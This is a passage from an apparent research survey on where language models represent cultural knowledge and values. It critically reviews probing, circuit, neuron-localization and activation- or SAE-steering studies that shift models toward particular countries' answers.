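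Some difference therefore remains after the original wording and names are removed, but much of what looks like culture in a model's output is easy to recognize from surface features. The remaining difference also comes from a small part of the output, since only 6.6% of the stories and articles contained a reference that met the study's criteria.

Training experiments can separate the two more cleanly. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same design and training recipe. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. Each training run produces a different arrangement of activations, so the researchers rotated one model's activations to match another's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. Then, for each of 50 pairs of opposed terms,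 such as "individualism" and "collectivism", they drew a line between the two terms and measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along it.

In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than English-only models with different random starting points differed from one another. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers. They remained when both models had seen the same amount of English, so a shortage of English training doesn't explain them.

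So learning Persian can change how a model represents English concepts, and asking every question in English doesn't remove the influence of other languages. The study doesn't show that this influence carries a culture's values. A second language moved some concepts toward one end of a contrast and some toward the other, and the contrasts included pairs such as rice and bread. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only the models' internal representations, so they don't know whether the shifts change the models' answers.

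### From topic to culture to answer

The other half of the case is that culture is spread across layers. The 2026 revision of *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents CulTrace, a method for describing in words what a model represents at each layer while it answers a cultural question.

The model receives a question in English, followed by an instruction to think about the answer. The researchers take one layer's activations for the tokens of that instruction and insert them into a decoder, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They trained a separate decoder for every layer of three models, 102 in total. They don't use activations from the question's own tokens, because the decoder could read the question from them and answer it itself. Another language model labels each of the decoder's descriptions by whether it mentions the question's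 topic, a culture or a specific answer. On a sample of 100 descriptions, its labels matched about 97% of those that two human annotators agreed on.

For a question about a snack in South Korea, for example, the descriptions refer to Japan at earlier layers and to Korea only at later ones. Under the labelling rules, a description that discusses snacks without any cultural framing counts as topic only. A mention of Japanese food counts as a "proximate" culture, because Japan is near Korea, and a mention of Korean food counts as the target culture. A description counts as an answer only if it identifies a particular snack. Across questions, Yu and colleagues found that in all three models the topic generally came first, followed by a region or a wrong culture, then the right culture, and then the answer.

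The Korean example doesn't establish that the model reaches Korea by way of a similar neighbour, because Japan may be a default that the decoder produces when the activations contain little about any culture. In Llama-8B, Japan was the most common wrong culture for all ten countries tested, including Algeria and Spain. In Ministral-8B, Inuit was the most common wrong culture for nine of the ten. Errors that vary with the target are more informative. For Algeria, Llama's decoders often produced North Africa, France and Morocco, and for Azerbaijan they produced Russia, Turkey and Kazakhstan. This pattern is consistent with a process that narrows from a region to a country.

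The right culture also appeared at later layers for some countries than for others. The table shows the average layer at which it first appeared in answers to BLEnD questions.

| Country | Llama-8B | Ministral-8B | Gemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| China | 12.8 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| Iran | 16.5 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
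| Algeria | 21.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the delay to the models' weaker representation of these countries. The pattern is less regular on a second set of questions, about food, rituals and traditions. Nepal came last in Llama and Gemma but ahead of Indonesia, Iran and Peru in Ministral. The question gives the model the country's name from the start, so the delay concerns only when the tokens of the instruction represent the country clearly enough for the decoder to name it. For Algeria, they often never did. Averaged over layers, Llama's decoders named Algeria correctly only 7% of the time, compared with 53% for Spain.

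CulTrace used questions about everyday facts, but similarities in values can also be found at many depths. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how far apart 43 countries are inside three models with how far apart those countries' answers to the World Values Survey are. At layers chosen in advance, the correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Geographical distance correlated with the survey at 0.25. The correlation peaked at layer 8 in Llama and layer 40 in Gemma, and was stable from layer 20 onward in Qwen, so no single depth would be suitable for editing all three models. These correlations could reflect knowledge about countries' values, without those values influencing the models' own advice.

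### Recognizing a name and producing it

CulTrace places the main problem in the middle layers, where a model may settle on the wrong culture or be slow to find the right one. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) argues that models usually distinguish cultures well enough internally but fail when they turn this information into words.

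They tested 18 open models on mythology, where the same role often exists in many traditions. For 27 roles and story elements, such as the supreme sky god, they recorded the matching name in ten traditions, including Greek, Norse, Finnish and Chinese. They then gave each model sentences such as "Thor embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tradition from the model's activations. In a separate test, they gave the model a tradition and a role and asked for the matching name.

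At its best layer, the probe identified the tradition 79% of the time on average. Guessing would give 10%, though a classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 60%. The models produced the right name 26% of the time, and 67% of the time when they could choose from the ten traditions' names for the same role. In every model, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the tradition but the model gave a wrong name, which happened in 65% of cases on average. Both failed in another 18%. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the loss occurs at the output stage, and recommend correcting the output rather than adding more cultural text to the training data.

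The tests don't fully support that conclusion, because the probe worked on sentences that already contained the name, whereas the model had to recall it. Many people would recognize a name as Finnish without being able to come up with it, and the same could be true of a model. The multiple-choice test also supplied the names. To show that the output stage loses a name, researchers would need to find that name in the model's activations while the model is failing to produce it.

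The wrong answers also give mixed support to the idea that models substitute dominant traditions for less familiar ones. In the multiple-choice test, 49% of errors on Roman questions were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% expected by chance. But when a model failed all five wordings of a question in the free-answer test, its five wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If models systematically replaced one tradition's names with another's, their errors should be more consistent.

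Both accounts could be correct, as Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge. Everyday customs in Algeria and the names of gods are different kinds of knowledge, and a model could fail to retrieve one and fail to express the other. The difference matters for editing because the two accounts imply different targets. Yu and colleagues suggest intervening in the middle layers, but that would not fix a fault at the output stage.

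The mythology study provides stronger evidence that retrieval depends on language. The researchers asked each question in five English wordings and five wordings in a living language associated with the tradition, such as Modern Greek or Finnish. A model's success on one wording correlated at 0.57 with its success on another in the same language, but at only 0.29 with its success in the other language. Models did better in English on Greek mythology (by 24 percentage points) and Egyptian mythology (by 18). They did better in Chinese and Finnish on the Chinese and Finnish traditions (by about 7 and 6 points), which a general weakness in languages other than English can't explain. Accepting a correct answer in either language raised the share of names recovered by 8 points over the better language alone.

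*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between where information is easiest to read and where it most affects the answer. In three models, probes trained to distinguish stereotyped answers from factual ones worked best in the middle layers, whereas the estimated influence on the output peaked at the final layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the last layer directly determines the next token. But someone who edits the layer with the best probe score may still miss the layers with the most influence.

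Tumurchuluun and colleagues also ablated individual SAE features and measured the change in stereotyping in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of features had similar effects in all three languages. Many of the effects were very small, and random variation can easily make a small effect look different across languages. The share was highest, at 18%, in the set of features whose ablation had the largest average effect, but even there, most features that changed stereotyping in one language couldn't be relied on to do the same in another.

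### How far circuits can be trusted

Much of the evidence about paths depends on circuits, which may poorly describe how a model does a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits meet two requirements, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts recur across examples of a task. It is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would.

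They examined five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Parts that recurred in at least half the examples made up the task's circuit. With one common method for estimating effects, the results depended heavily on the size of the parts:

| Parts counted | Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another's |
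|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Whole components recur across examples but support every task, while neurons are specific to a task but few of them recur. Another estimation method showed the same contrast, but the two methods often disagreed about which parts belonged to a circuit. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23 at the level of whole components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped at 0.56.

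This is a serious problem for the comparison between languages. Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the model that Cho and colleagues used, and found that they behaved much like neurons. They were specific to a task but only slightly more consistent from example to example. Transcoder features may behave the same way, in which case two English questions about the same Mexican custom could share few connections if their wording differed. Cho and colleagues' scores of 0.89 to 0.97 for American and British English show that tracing gives stable results when the wording barely changes, so the scores of 0.01 to 0.03 between languages are not just measurement noise. But they did not report a score for two different wordings in one language, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the change of language and how much from the change of wording.

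The evidence for dependence on language goes beyond circuits. The mythology study found that success carried over less well between languages than between different wordings in the same language. That test used only the models' answers, so Li and Subramani's objection doesn't apply to it.

### Important parts of a spread-out process

Even when processing is spread out, some parts can matter far more than others. In Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, the recurring neurons made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, but ablating them substantially lowered accuracy on most tasks. Yamamoto and colleagues' culture-general neurons may be similar, since a model could depend heavily on them and still use many other neurons for any particular question. The culture-general neurons are concentrated in the early and middle layers, which is compatible with CulTrace's finding that models usually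 settle on a culture around the middle of the network.

The evidence in this section counts against the idea that a culture has its own set of neurons that works independently of language. If some neurons serve both the Persian language and Iranian culture, researchers who subtract a model's language neurons to isolate its culture neurons would discard some of the neurons they are looking for. But culture is not completely tied to language, since Zhao and colleagues found some culture-sensitive neurons using only English questions.

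A developer who wants a model to give more weight to obedience when it advises Egyptian families has to test the edit on new situations in both English and Arabic. An edit that succeeds on English stories set in Egypt may do much less when a parent in Cairo asks for advice in Arabic.

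## The case for steering directions without isolating neurons

A developer who wants a model to answer differently about Egypt may not need to know which neurons produce its current answers. Every layer reads from the residual stream, so a vector added there at a suitable depth changes the input to all later layers. On this view, cultural values can be spread across thousands of neurons and still be easy to control. The evidence comes mainly from steering experiments, which test whether adding a direction is enough to change an answer.

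### Finding the right depth

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, studied questions with two possible answers, one American and one from another country. ("Localized" in the title means adapted to a culture.) The questions cover names, cities, food, festivals and customs. For example, is the user's name more likely to be Sergey or Bill? The researchers used English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, and assumed that someone who asks in Russian wants the Russian answer.

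Most of the seven models tested often missed that answer when the language was the only clue. They did much better when an English prompt began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia". In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, the gap was 35 percentage points. Adding one word to the prompt, such as the name of a local dish or currency, greatly narrowed the gap.

The researchers used activation patching on Gemma-2-9b to find where such a cue takes effect. In one version, the target prompt was a question in Russian that named no country, with options numbered 1 and 2. The source prompt was the same question with the country stated and the options lettered A and B. They copied the last token's activation after one layer of the source run into the target run and looked at the answer.

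Because the two prompts label their options differently, the output shows what the copied activation carried. Suppose Bill is option 1 in the target prompt and A in the source prompt, while Sergey is 2 and B. If the patched run still outputs "1", the activation had no useful effect. If it outputs "B", which isn't an option in the target prompt, the activation already contained the source run's final answer. If it outputs "2", the activation carried the Russian context but not the finished answer, and the rest of the target run used that context to select from its own options.

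This last outcome became common at about layer 23 of the model's 42 and faded at about layer 30. The effect appeared at the same layers, but was weaker, when the source was a translated question that named no country and the target was its English original. Asking in a country's language and naming the country therefore seem to act at the same depth.

Patching replaces the whole residual stream at a token, which consists of thousands of numbers. It can therefore show that information about a culture is available at a certain layer, but not that a single direction carries it.

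### One vector per country

To test that, Veselovsky and colleagues calculated a steering vector for each country as a difference of means:

v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x⁻)

D⁺ is a set of prompts that name the country, D⁻ is the same questions without the country's name, and h is the last token's activation at the chosen layer. The vector v is the average of h over D⁺ minus its average over D⁻. If one of the numbers in h averages 0.5 over the prompts that name Turkey and 0.2 over the others, v is 0.3 in that position. The researchers then multiplied v by a strength α and added it to the activation, as Dang and colleagues did with vectors made from opposed options. With α set to 2, steering adds 0.6 in that position for each new token the model generates.

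The researchers tried layers 15 to 30 and steering strengths from −2 to 2. Steering helped from about layer 19 to about layer 28, which roughly agrees with the patching results. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended culture. Guessing would score 50%.

| Questions | No country named | Steered, vector from English prompts | Steered, vector from translated prompts | Steered, vector from questions about names | Country named |
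|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 68.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Names | 60.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 90.9 |
| Food, customs and laws | 55.7 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

A single vector clearly has an effect, but it is a poor substitute for naming the country. It closed 45% to 65% of the gap on cities when the researchers calculated it from all four sets of questions, and only 16% to 30% on CulturalBench. They report results for the best combination of layer and strength for each country, which probably overstates the vectors' effect a little. But the best strength was usually 2, the highest they tried, so a higher strength might have worked better.

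The vectors carry over well between languages. Adding one calculated from English prompts moved answers to questions in the other languages toward the local culture, and subtracting it moved them toward the United States. Veselovsky and colleagues also made vectors from the difference between a translated question and its English original, with no country named in either. These raised accuracy by about 7 points on average, less than the vectors made by naming the country. In this model, then, the useful direction reflects more than the difference between two languages.

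Transfer between topics is harder to judge. A vector made only from questions about names raised accuracy by 24 points on cities and by 8 points on food, customs and laws. Making particular names more likely can't explain these gains, so the vector must encode something more general about the country. On CulturalBench, the same vector added only 1.7 points over 1,368 questions, which could be partly chance.

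A country's vector may also encode a region rather than that country alone. Veselovsky and colleagues asked in English for a traditional dance or a local recipe and added each country's vector. The French vector produced the cancan and cassoulet, and the American one produced square dancing and clam chowder. But the Turkish vector produced a Syrian pepper dip and the dabke, which the model described as a dance of the Levant. The vector for Bangladesh produced bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are only a few examples, but they resemble CulTrace's finding that models often represent a region before they represent the right country. A developer who steers toward one country might therefore get answers that fit a neighbouring one.

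### More than "not American"

Since one of the two options was always American, a vector could raise the scores for every other country just by making the American option less likely. This is plausible because models often start close to an American default. *The Culture Within* measured how far naming each of 75 countries shifted the internal state of three other models just before they answered, and naming the United States shifted it least in all three. A vector for almost any other country is therefore likely to include some movement away from the United States.

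Veselovsky and colleagues also tested a "universal" vector. For each country, they averaged the vectors of the other four and applied the result to questions about the country they had left out. With two options, this raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points. But for the United States, the best strength was −2. Subtracting the average of the Bangladeshi, French, Russian and Turkish vectors made the model choose American answers more often, as one would expect if that average largely represented "not American".

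The researchers then repeated the test with five options, one from each country, so that ruling out the American answer would still leave four. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Country | No country named | Steered, average of the other four vectors | Steered, country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
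| Russia | 28.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

The American row is the most convincing. Here the best strength was +2, so adding the average of four non-American vectors raised the share of American answers to English questions from 22% to 37%. A vector that only meant "not American" could not do that. The four vectors may share a signal that the answer depends on a particular place, with the model then possibly inferring which place from the language of the question.

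The other rows are less decisive. If the American option also received 22% of the unaided answers in the other languages, removing it and redistributing those answers proportionally would raise Russia from 28.6% to about 37%, while the universal vector raised it to 56.5%. The same calculation gives 54% for Bangladesh and 30% for France, about what the universal vector achieved. For those two countries, avoiding the American answer could explain the whole effect of the universal vector, but not the 71.9% that Bangladesh's own vector reached.

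So the vectors carry more than a rejection of American answers, but the case for one universal cultural direction is preliminary. Veselovsky and colleagues say they did not evaluate it rigorously. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they still claim that individual vectors work across languages and tasks, but they no longer mention a vector common to all cultures.

### Steering with a few selected features

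A difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average. If the prompts that name Turkey are also longer or more personal, the vector will include those differences too. Several groups have therefore tried to build vectors from SAE features, which should let them keep only the cultural part.

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for 14 cultures with existing SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected about 1,500 questions per country from the World Values Survey, a Pew survey of global attitudes, a benchmark of social norms and BLEnD. They then gave each SAE feature two scores for each culture:

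specificity = μ(C) − μ(other cultures)

injection effect = μ(C) − μ(same questions without the culture)

Here μ is the feature's average activation. A feature that averages 3.0 on questions about China, 0.2 on questions about other countries, and 0.1 on the China questions with the country removed would score 2.8 (3.0 − 0.2) and 2.9 (3.0 − 0.1). Zou and colleagues treat features that score high on both as cultural.

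They next tested whether the same features stood out when the wording changed. They wrote five paraphrases of each item, and the highest-scoring features overlapped more between paraphrases than between unrelated statements about different cultures. They also compared questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In the early layers, sentences about different cultures in the same format shared more top features than sentences about the same culture in different formats, but this reversed at about layer 19. By the final layers, the top five features for the same culture overlapped by about 25% between the two formats, compared with less than 10% between cultures. An overlap of 25% means that two of the five features in each list are the same.

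Zou and colleagues conclude that the features represent abstract cultural concepts rather than surface wording. But their example paraphrases all keep the country's name, as in "What is the most renowned traditional sport in <country>?" A feature that only detects the word "China" would score highly on both measures and still respond to every such paraphrase. Yamamoto and colleagues used reading exercises to identify neurons that only carry a country's name from the question to the answer, and the same exercises would help check for this problem here.

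The same doubt applies to the ablation results. Removing the top ten features at layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B lowered accuracy on multiple-choice cultural questions from about 57% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Removing ten random features made little difference. But if the top ten features detect country names, removing them may have kept the model from identifying which country a question was about without erasing its knowledge of that country. Random features are also a weak control, because most SAE features are inactive on any given text and removing inactive features has no effect. A fairer control would be ten equally active features unrelated to culture.

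The depth, layer 23, is more credible because Veselovsky and colleagues' patching effect also appeared there in the same family of models, although they used a different method and different questions.

To steer the model, Zou and colleagues averaged the SAE's output directions for the target features, doubled the result and subtracted the average direction of features tied to wrong answers. They needed only 50 labelled examples per culture to choose the features. They compared this method with plain activation steering and with cultural prompting, which tells the model which culture to answer for. The paper's averages don't match its figures for the eight cultures tested, so the table gives averages recalculated from those figures.

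| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering or cultural prompt | 60.3% | 53.4% |
| Steering with non-cultural features | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| Plain activation steering | 61.6% | 56.4% |
| Cultural prompting | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| Steering with cultural SAE features | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| Cultural prompting and SAE features | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Steering with SAE features beat plain steering by 3 to 5 points. It beat prompting with a simple instruction by 0.4 points in Llama and 2.4 in Gemma, too little to establish that it is better. The results also differed by culture. In Llama, SAE steering did better than prompting on Assam (62% against 57%) and Northern Nigeria (62% against 56%), but worse on Spain (68% against 75%) and the United States (73% against 76%).

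The best layer for steering was 25 in Gemma but 4 in Llama, which has 32 layers. Layer 4 is surprisingly early for features that represent abstract culture, and it would be a more natural place for features that detect a country's name.

### Combining thousands of features

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined large numbers of SAE features from every layer instead of a handful from one. They started with 4,334 statements about 22 countries, about half from an existing collection and half written by GPT-4.1 to cover less obvious customs. For each feature, they calculated the mutual information between its activation and the country, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They kept the most informative features up to a fixed share of the total.

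A text's activations on these features form its "cultural embedding". Averaging the embeddings of all the statements about a country gives a prototype, p. The steering vector comes from the difference between the target's prototype and the average of the others:

δ = p(target) − mean of p(other countries) and v = Wᵀδ

W contains each SAE feature's direction in the residual stream. If a feature for olive oil has an average activation of 4 on statements about Greece and 1 on statements about other countries, the vector for Greece includes that feature's direction multiplied by 3. Features that are equally active for every country cancel out.

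Many of the features have recognizable meanings. One that responds to olives and olive oil is shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and another responds to Indian cuisine and institutions. Features in the early layers mostly respond to words such as "Indian", while later ones respond to topics such as food, institutions and geopolitics. This supports the suspicion that a cultural feature from a very early layer may do little more than detect words.

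The selected features are less stable than one might expect from the vectors. When Khanuja and colleagues used only the statements from the existing collection, they selected 4,473 features, only 888 of which were also selected using the full data. The most informative features were largely the same, but the lower-ranked ones changed. Steering evidently doesn't require a short or fixed list of parts, which supports the view that controlling a model's behavior and isolating the parts responsible are separate problems.

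To test the vectors, the researchers asked for recipes, stories and other open-ended writing. Two language models compared each steered response with one from an unsteered model whose prompt included "I am from" followed by the country's name. In Gemma-2-9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. On rarity, or how uncommon the cultural references were, it won 53% and lost 17%. Using the vector and the country's name together won 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against the name alone.

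These results favour steering more than those of Veselovsky and colleagues, but part of the advantage comes from the study's design. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the smallest steering strength that kept the text fluent and scored higher on culture than prompting with the country's name, so steering was likely to win the later comparison. The judges were also language models, which may give a story a higher score for mentioning more dishes and festivals, whether or not someone from the country would find it natural. The main comparisons are with prompting, not with a plain steering vector, so they don't show whether the SAE was necessary.

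Even with this advantage, steering toward Egypt did worse on faithfulness than naming the country, winning 5 of 25 comparisons, tying 9 and losing 11. Steering toward Israel had a similar result. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 comparisons and lost 5. The researchers suggest that the vector carries relevant knowledge about Egypt but doesn't identify the country clearly enough by itself, though they don't know why.

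### Learning the vector from preferred answers

All the vectors so far come from averages of what the model does when it reads certain texts. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, instead trained a vector to produce the answers they wanted. Their method adds the vector v to the SAE's features:

h′ = Dec(ReLU(Enc(h) + λv)) + (h − Dec(Enc(h)))

Enc converts the activation h into SAE features, ReLU sets any negative values to zero, and Dec converts the features back. SAEs never reproduce an activation perfectly, so the last part of the formula adds back what is lost. The training data pairs a culturally right answer with a wrong one. Training keeps the model and the SAE fixed and adjusts only v, so that adding v makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one and subtracting v does the opposite.

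Bounhar and colleagues built a benchmark of 15 cultures in five languages, with several cultures per language so that a method can't succeed just by recognizing the language. The Arabic questions, for instance, cover Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the Levant and Morocco. They generated the answers with Google's Gemini and filtered them, so the answers counted as correct partly reflect Gemini's portrayal of each culture.

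The YaPO paper compares YaPO with plain difference-of-means steering, a version that averages SAE features without training, and BiPO, which learns a vector from preferred answers but doesn't use an SAE. The table gives averages over the 15 cultures for Gemma-2-2B. Another language model scored the free-form answers from 0 to 10.

| Method | Multiple choice, country named | Multiple choice, no country named | Free answers, no country named |
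|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30% | 23% | 4.7 |
| Plain steering | 41% | 33% | 2.6 |
| Averaged SAE features | 39% | 31% | 4.7 |
| BiPO | 33% | 27% | 4.9 |
| YaPO | 43% | 36% | 4.9 |

On multiple-choice questions, YaPO was only 2 to 3 points better than plain steering, which needs no training. The difference was larger in free answers, where plain steering nearly halved the score. A developer who tested a vector only on multiple-choice questions could conclude that it worked and release a model that writes much worse. But YaPO was no better than BiPO in free answers, so the benefit there seems to come from training the vector rather than from the SAE.

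YaPO was also easier to train and adjust. Its training loss fell below 0.1 in under 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Accuracy with plain steering often collapsed at strengths above 0.5, but YaPO remained stable at 1.5 or 2. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed within one point of the original model's under all four methods.

The Arabic results show how hard it is to separate cultures that share a language. When the prompt named no country, both plain steering and YaPO raised accuracy on Egyptian questions from 36% to 44%. On Moroccan questions, the unsteered model scored 12.6%, plain steering lowered this to 10.4%, and YaPO raised it only to 14.0%.

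YaPO's advantage mostly disappeared in the larger Gemma-2-9B, which Bounhar and colleagues tested on Arabic. When multiple-choice questions didn't name a country, the unsteered model and plain steering both scored 22%, YaPO 23% and BiPO 24%. In free answers, averaging SAE features without training worked best. They tuned the steering strength for plain steering and averaged features but not for YaPO or BiPO, so the comparison may understate what the learned vectors can do. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a learned SAE vector will be better in larger models.

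### From countries to values

A vector for Egypt would be an imprecise way to make a model give more weight to obedience when it advises Egyptian families. It would bring in Egyptian food, names and customs along with any values, and the developer could not set obedience separately from religion or national pride. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) raises a related problem. It used one fixed vector per country as a baseline in Phi-4, and describes the result as consistent with a mismatch between a single direction and a target with six attributes. It adds that a more thorough search for directions might do better.

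The alternative to isolating neurons is to steer along a direction for the value itself. Apart from Dang and colleagues' steering along the axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, direct tests are rare. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) ran a small one, a pilot in the appendix of *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, which is mainly about personality traits. They took 16 statements from a psychological scale of individualism and collectivism and had a language model write 20 situations for each. Every situation came with an individualistic and a collectivistic reaction in otherwise similar wording, which gave 320 pairs.

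The researchers ran these reactions through an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and looked for SAE features that were active much more often on one kind of reaction than on the other. They then steered with each candidate feature and checked how this affected the model's answer to a question. This check matters because a feature can track a trait without controlling it. In the personality experiments, one feature was active on 88% of conscientious reactions and 10% of careless ones, but steering with it barely changed what the model wrote.

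Zhang and colleagues report that many features passed the check, and give examples from two. Unsteered, the model answered that independence and interdependence both matter but interdependence matters more. Steering with either feature in the positive direction made it favour independence and self-reliance, and steering in the negative direction made it favour interdependence without reservation. One feature was at layer 8 and the other at layer 22, so this answer could be changed at more than one depth.

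The pilot shows that changing one SAE feature can reverse a model's stated opinion on a question of values when the prompt names no country. But each candidate feature had to pass only one question, and the paper gives no success rate or results on new dilemmas for this value. A model that praises self-reliance when asked directly might still tell a ten-year-old to stay in the club her father chose. The examples also use a steering strength of 20, compared with 5 in the personality experiments, which is a much stronger push if the two scales are the same.

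## Do different methods find the same culture neurons?

Steering can change a model's answers without anyone knowing which neurons produce them, but a developer who wants to edit only the neurons responsible for a culture has to find them first. The two main methods for finding them give conflicting results. CAPE scores neurons by how often they are active on each culture's texts, while CULNIG scores them by how much they add to the probability of a correct answer.

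| | CAPE | CULNIG |
|---|---|---|
| Where most of the neurons are | Upper layers | Early and middle layers |
| Neurons shared across cultures | None common to all six | 4,268 to 14,273 culture-general neurons, depending on the model |
| Effect of masking one culture's neurons on other cultures | Very small | Related cultures often suffer too, as Spain does with Mexico's neurons |

### What counts as shared or specific

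The two studies disagree about shared neurons mostly because they define them differently, so both results could be true of the same model. Namazifard and Galke looked for neurons that were specific to all six of their cultures, which an entropy score almost rules out. Yamamoto and colleagues added up each neuron's scores on questions about 16 cultures and kept the neurons with the highest totals, so a neuron can count as culture-general without helping with every culture.

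"Culture-specific" also has a much looser meaning in CULNIG. A neuron stays in a country's set only if it passes this test:

z = (s − μ) / σ ≥ 0.5

Here s is the neuron's score for that country, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for all 16 countries. Suppose a neuron contributes equally to answers about twelve countries, scoring 1 for each, and contributes nothing to answers about the other four, scoring 0. Then μ is 0.75, σ is 0.43 and z is 0.58, so the neuron passes as specific to each of the twelve. CAPE would reject a neuron whose activity is spread so evenly. CULNIG's lenient cutoff may therefore cause some of the spillover between countries, and CAPE's strict cutoff may partly explain why the spillover is absent there.

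No two of the six cultures in Namazifard and Galke's study share a language, the way Mexico and Spain do. Masking the Persian neurons would therefore leave Danish texts unharmed even if those neurons responded only to Persian spelling.

The evidence for spillover has its own weakness, because Yamamoto and colleagues summarize it with ranks, and a country can rank second even if it loses very little accuracy. When they masked Mexico's neurons, Mexico had an average rank of 1.17 for lost accuracy, where 1 is the largest loss, Spain had 3.83 and Indonesia had 4.00. Indonesia was also almost level with Spain, although it has much less in common with Mexico. When they masked Spain's neurons, the UK (3.17) ranked higher for lost accuracy than Mexico (4.33).

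### The failed reproduction of CAPE

Different definitions don't explain the disagreement over layers as easily. In the 48-layer Gemma-3-12b, seven MLPs between layers 7 and 14 contain 48% of the culture-general neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues also ran CAPE on this model, using Namazifard and Galke's code and texts, and found Chinese neurons mostly in deeper layers.

The rerun matched the original study on where the neurons are but not on what they do. The table shows how many neurons the rerun found for each language and culture, and how many "pure" culture neurons remained after removing those that also counted as language neurons.

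| Culture | Language neurons | Culture neurons | Pure culture neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 914 | 412 | 60 |
| German | 1,087 | 477 | 80 |
| Russian | 1,157 | 810 | 221 |
| Persian | 1,115 | 718 | 264 |
| English | 773 | 1,059 | 644 |
| Chinese | 2,440 | 3,897 | 2,462 |

About 85% of the Danish culture neurons and 83% of the German ones were also language neurons. Excluding language neurons left half of all the culture neurons, close to the 57% average in the original study, but two thirds of those left were Chinese culture neurons.

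Masking the language neurons or the full sets of culture neurons raised perplexity most on texts from the matching culture, as in the original study. Masking the pure neurons had little effect, whereas Namazifard and Galke had found that these neurons accounted for much of the increase in perplexity. Yamamoto and colleagues also masked each of the three kinds of set and tested accuracy on questions from BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd, an etiquette benchmark, but found no significant change.

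For Danish and German, the pure sets may be too small to have much effect. Chinese is a fairer comparison, since CAPE's 2,462 pure neurons are nearly as many as the 2,667 that CULNIG selected for China. Masking CULNIG's set lowered accuracy on questions about China more than on questions about any other country. Masking CAPE's set made no significant difference, so the number of neurons can't explain the different results.

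This is a serious problem for the claim that CAPE isolates culture, but it doesn't refute the claim. Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, while the original study used the base model, and the two studies may also have differed in details such as input length. Namazifard and Galke reported more neurons for Danish and Persian than for English, in both the language and culture sets. In the rerun, the order was the same for language neurons but reversed for culture neurons. If instruction tuning were the only cause, one might expect the language neurons to change too, so the handling of the cultural texts is worth checking. Repeating the test on the base model would help separate the two explanations.

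### Why the layers differ

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the two scores measure different things. A neuron can be active throughout a Persian text without helping the model answer any question about Iran, and CULNIG's gradient-based score for that neuron should be low.

But their own experiments suggest that averaging over tokens matters at least as much as the choice between activations and gradients. When they replaced each neuron's highest score across a question's tokens with the average, CULNIG selected neurons that mattered much less, mainly in the earliest and latest MLPs. A second gradient-based score that uses every token gave similar results.

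CAPE also averages over tokens, so it tends to select neurons that respond to frequent patterns, such as common word endings. This could explain why it selects neurons near the top of the model that have little effect on answers.

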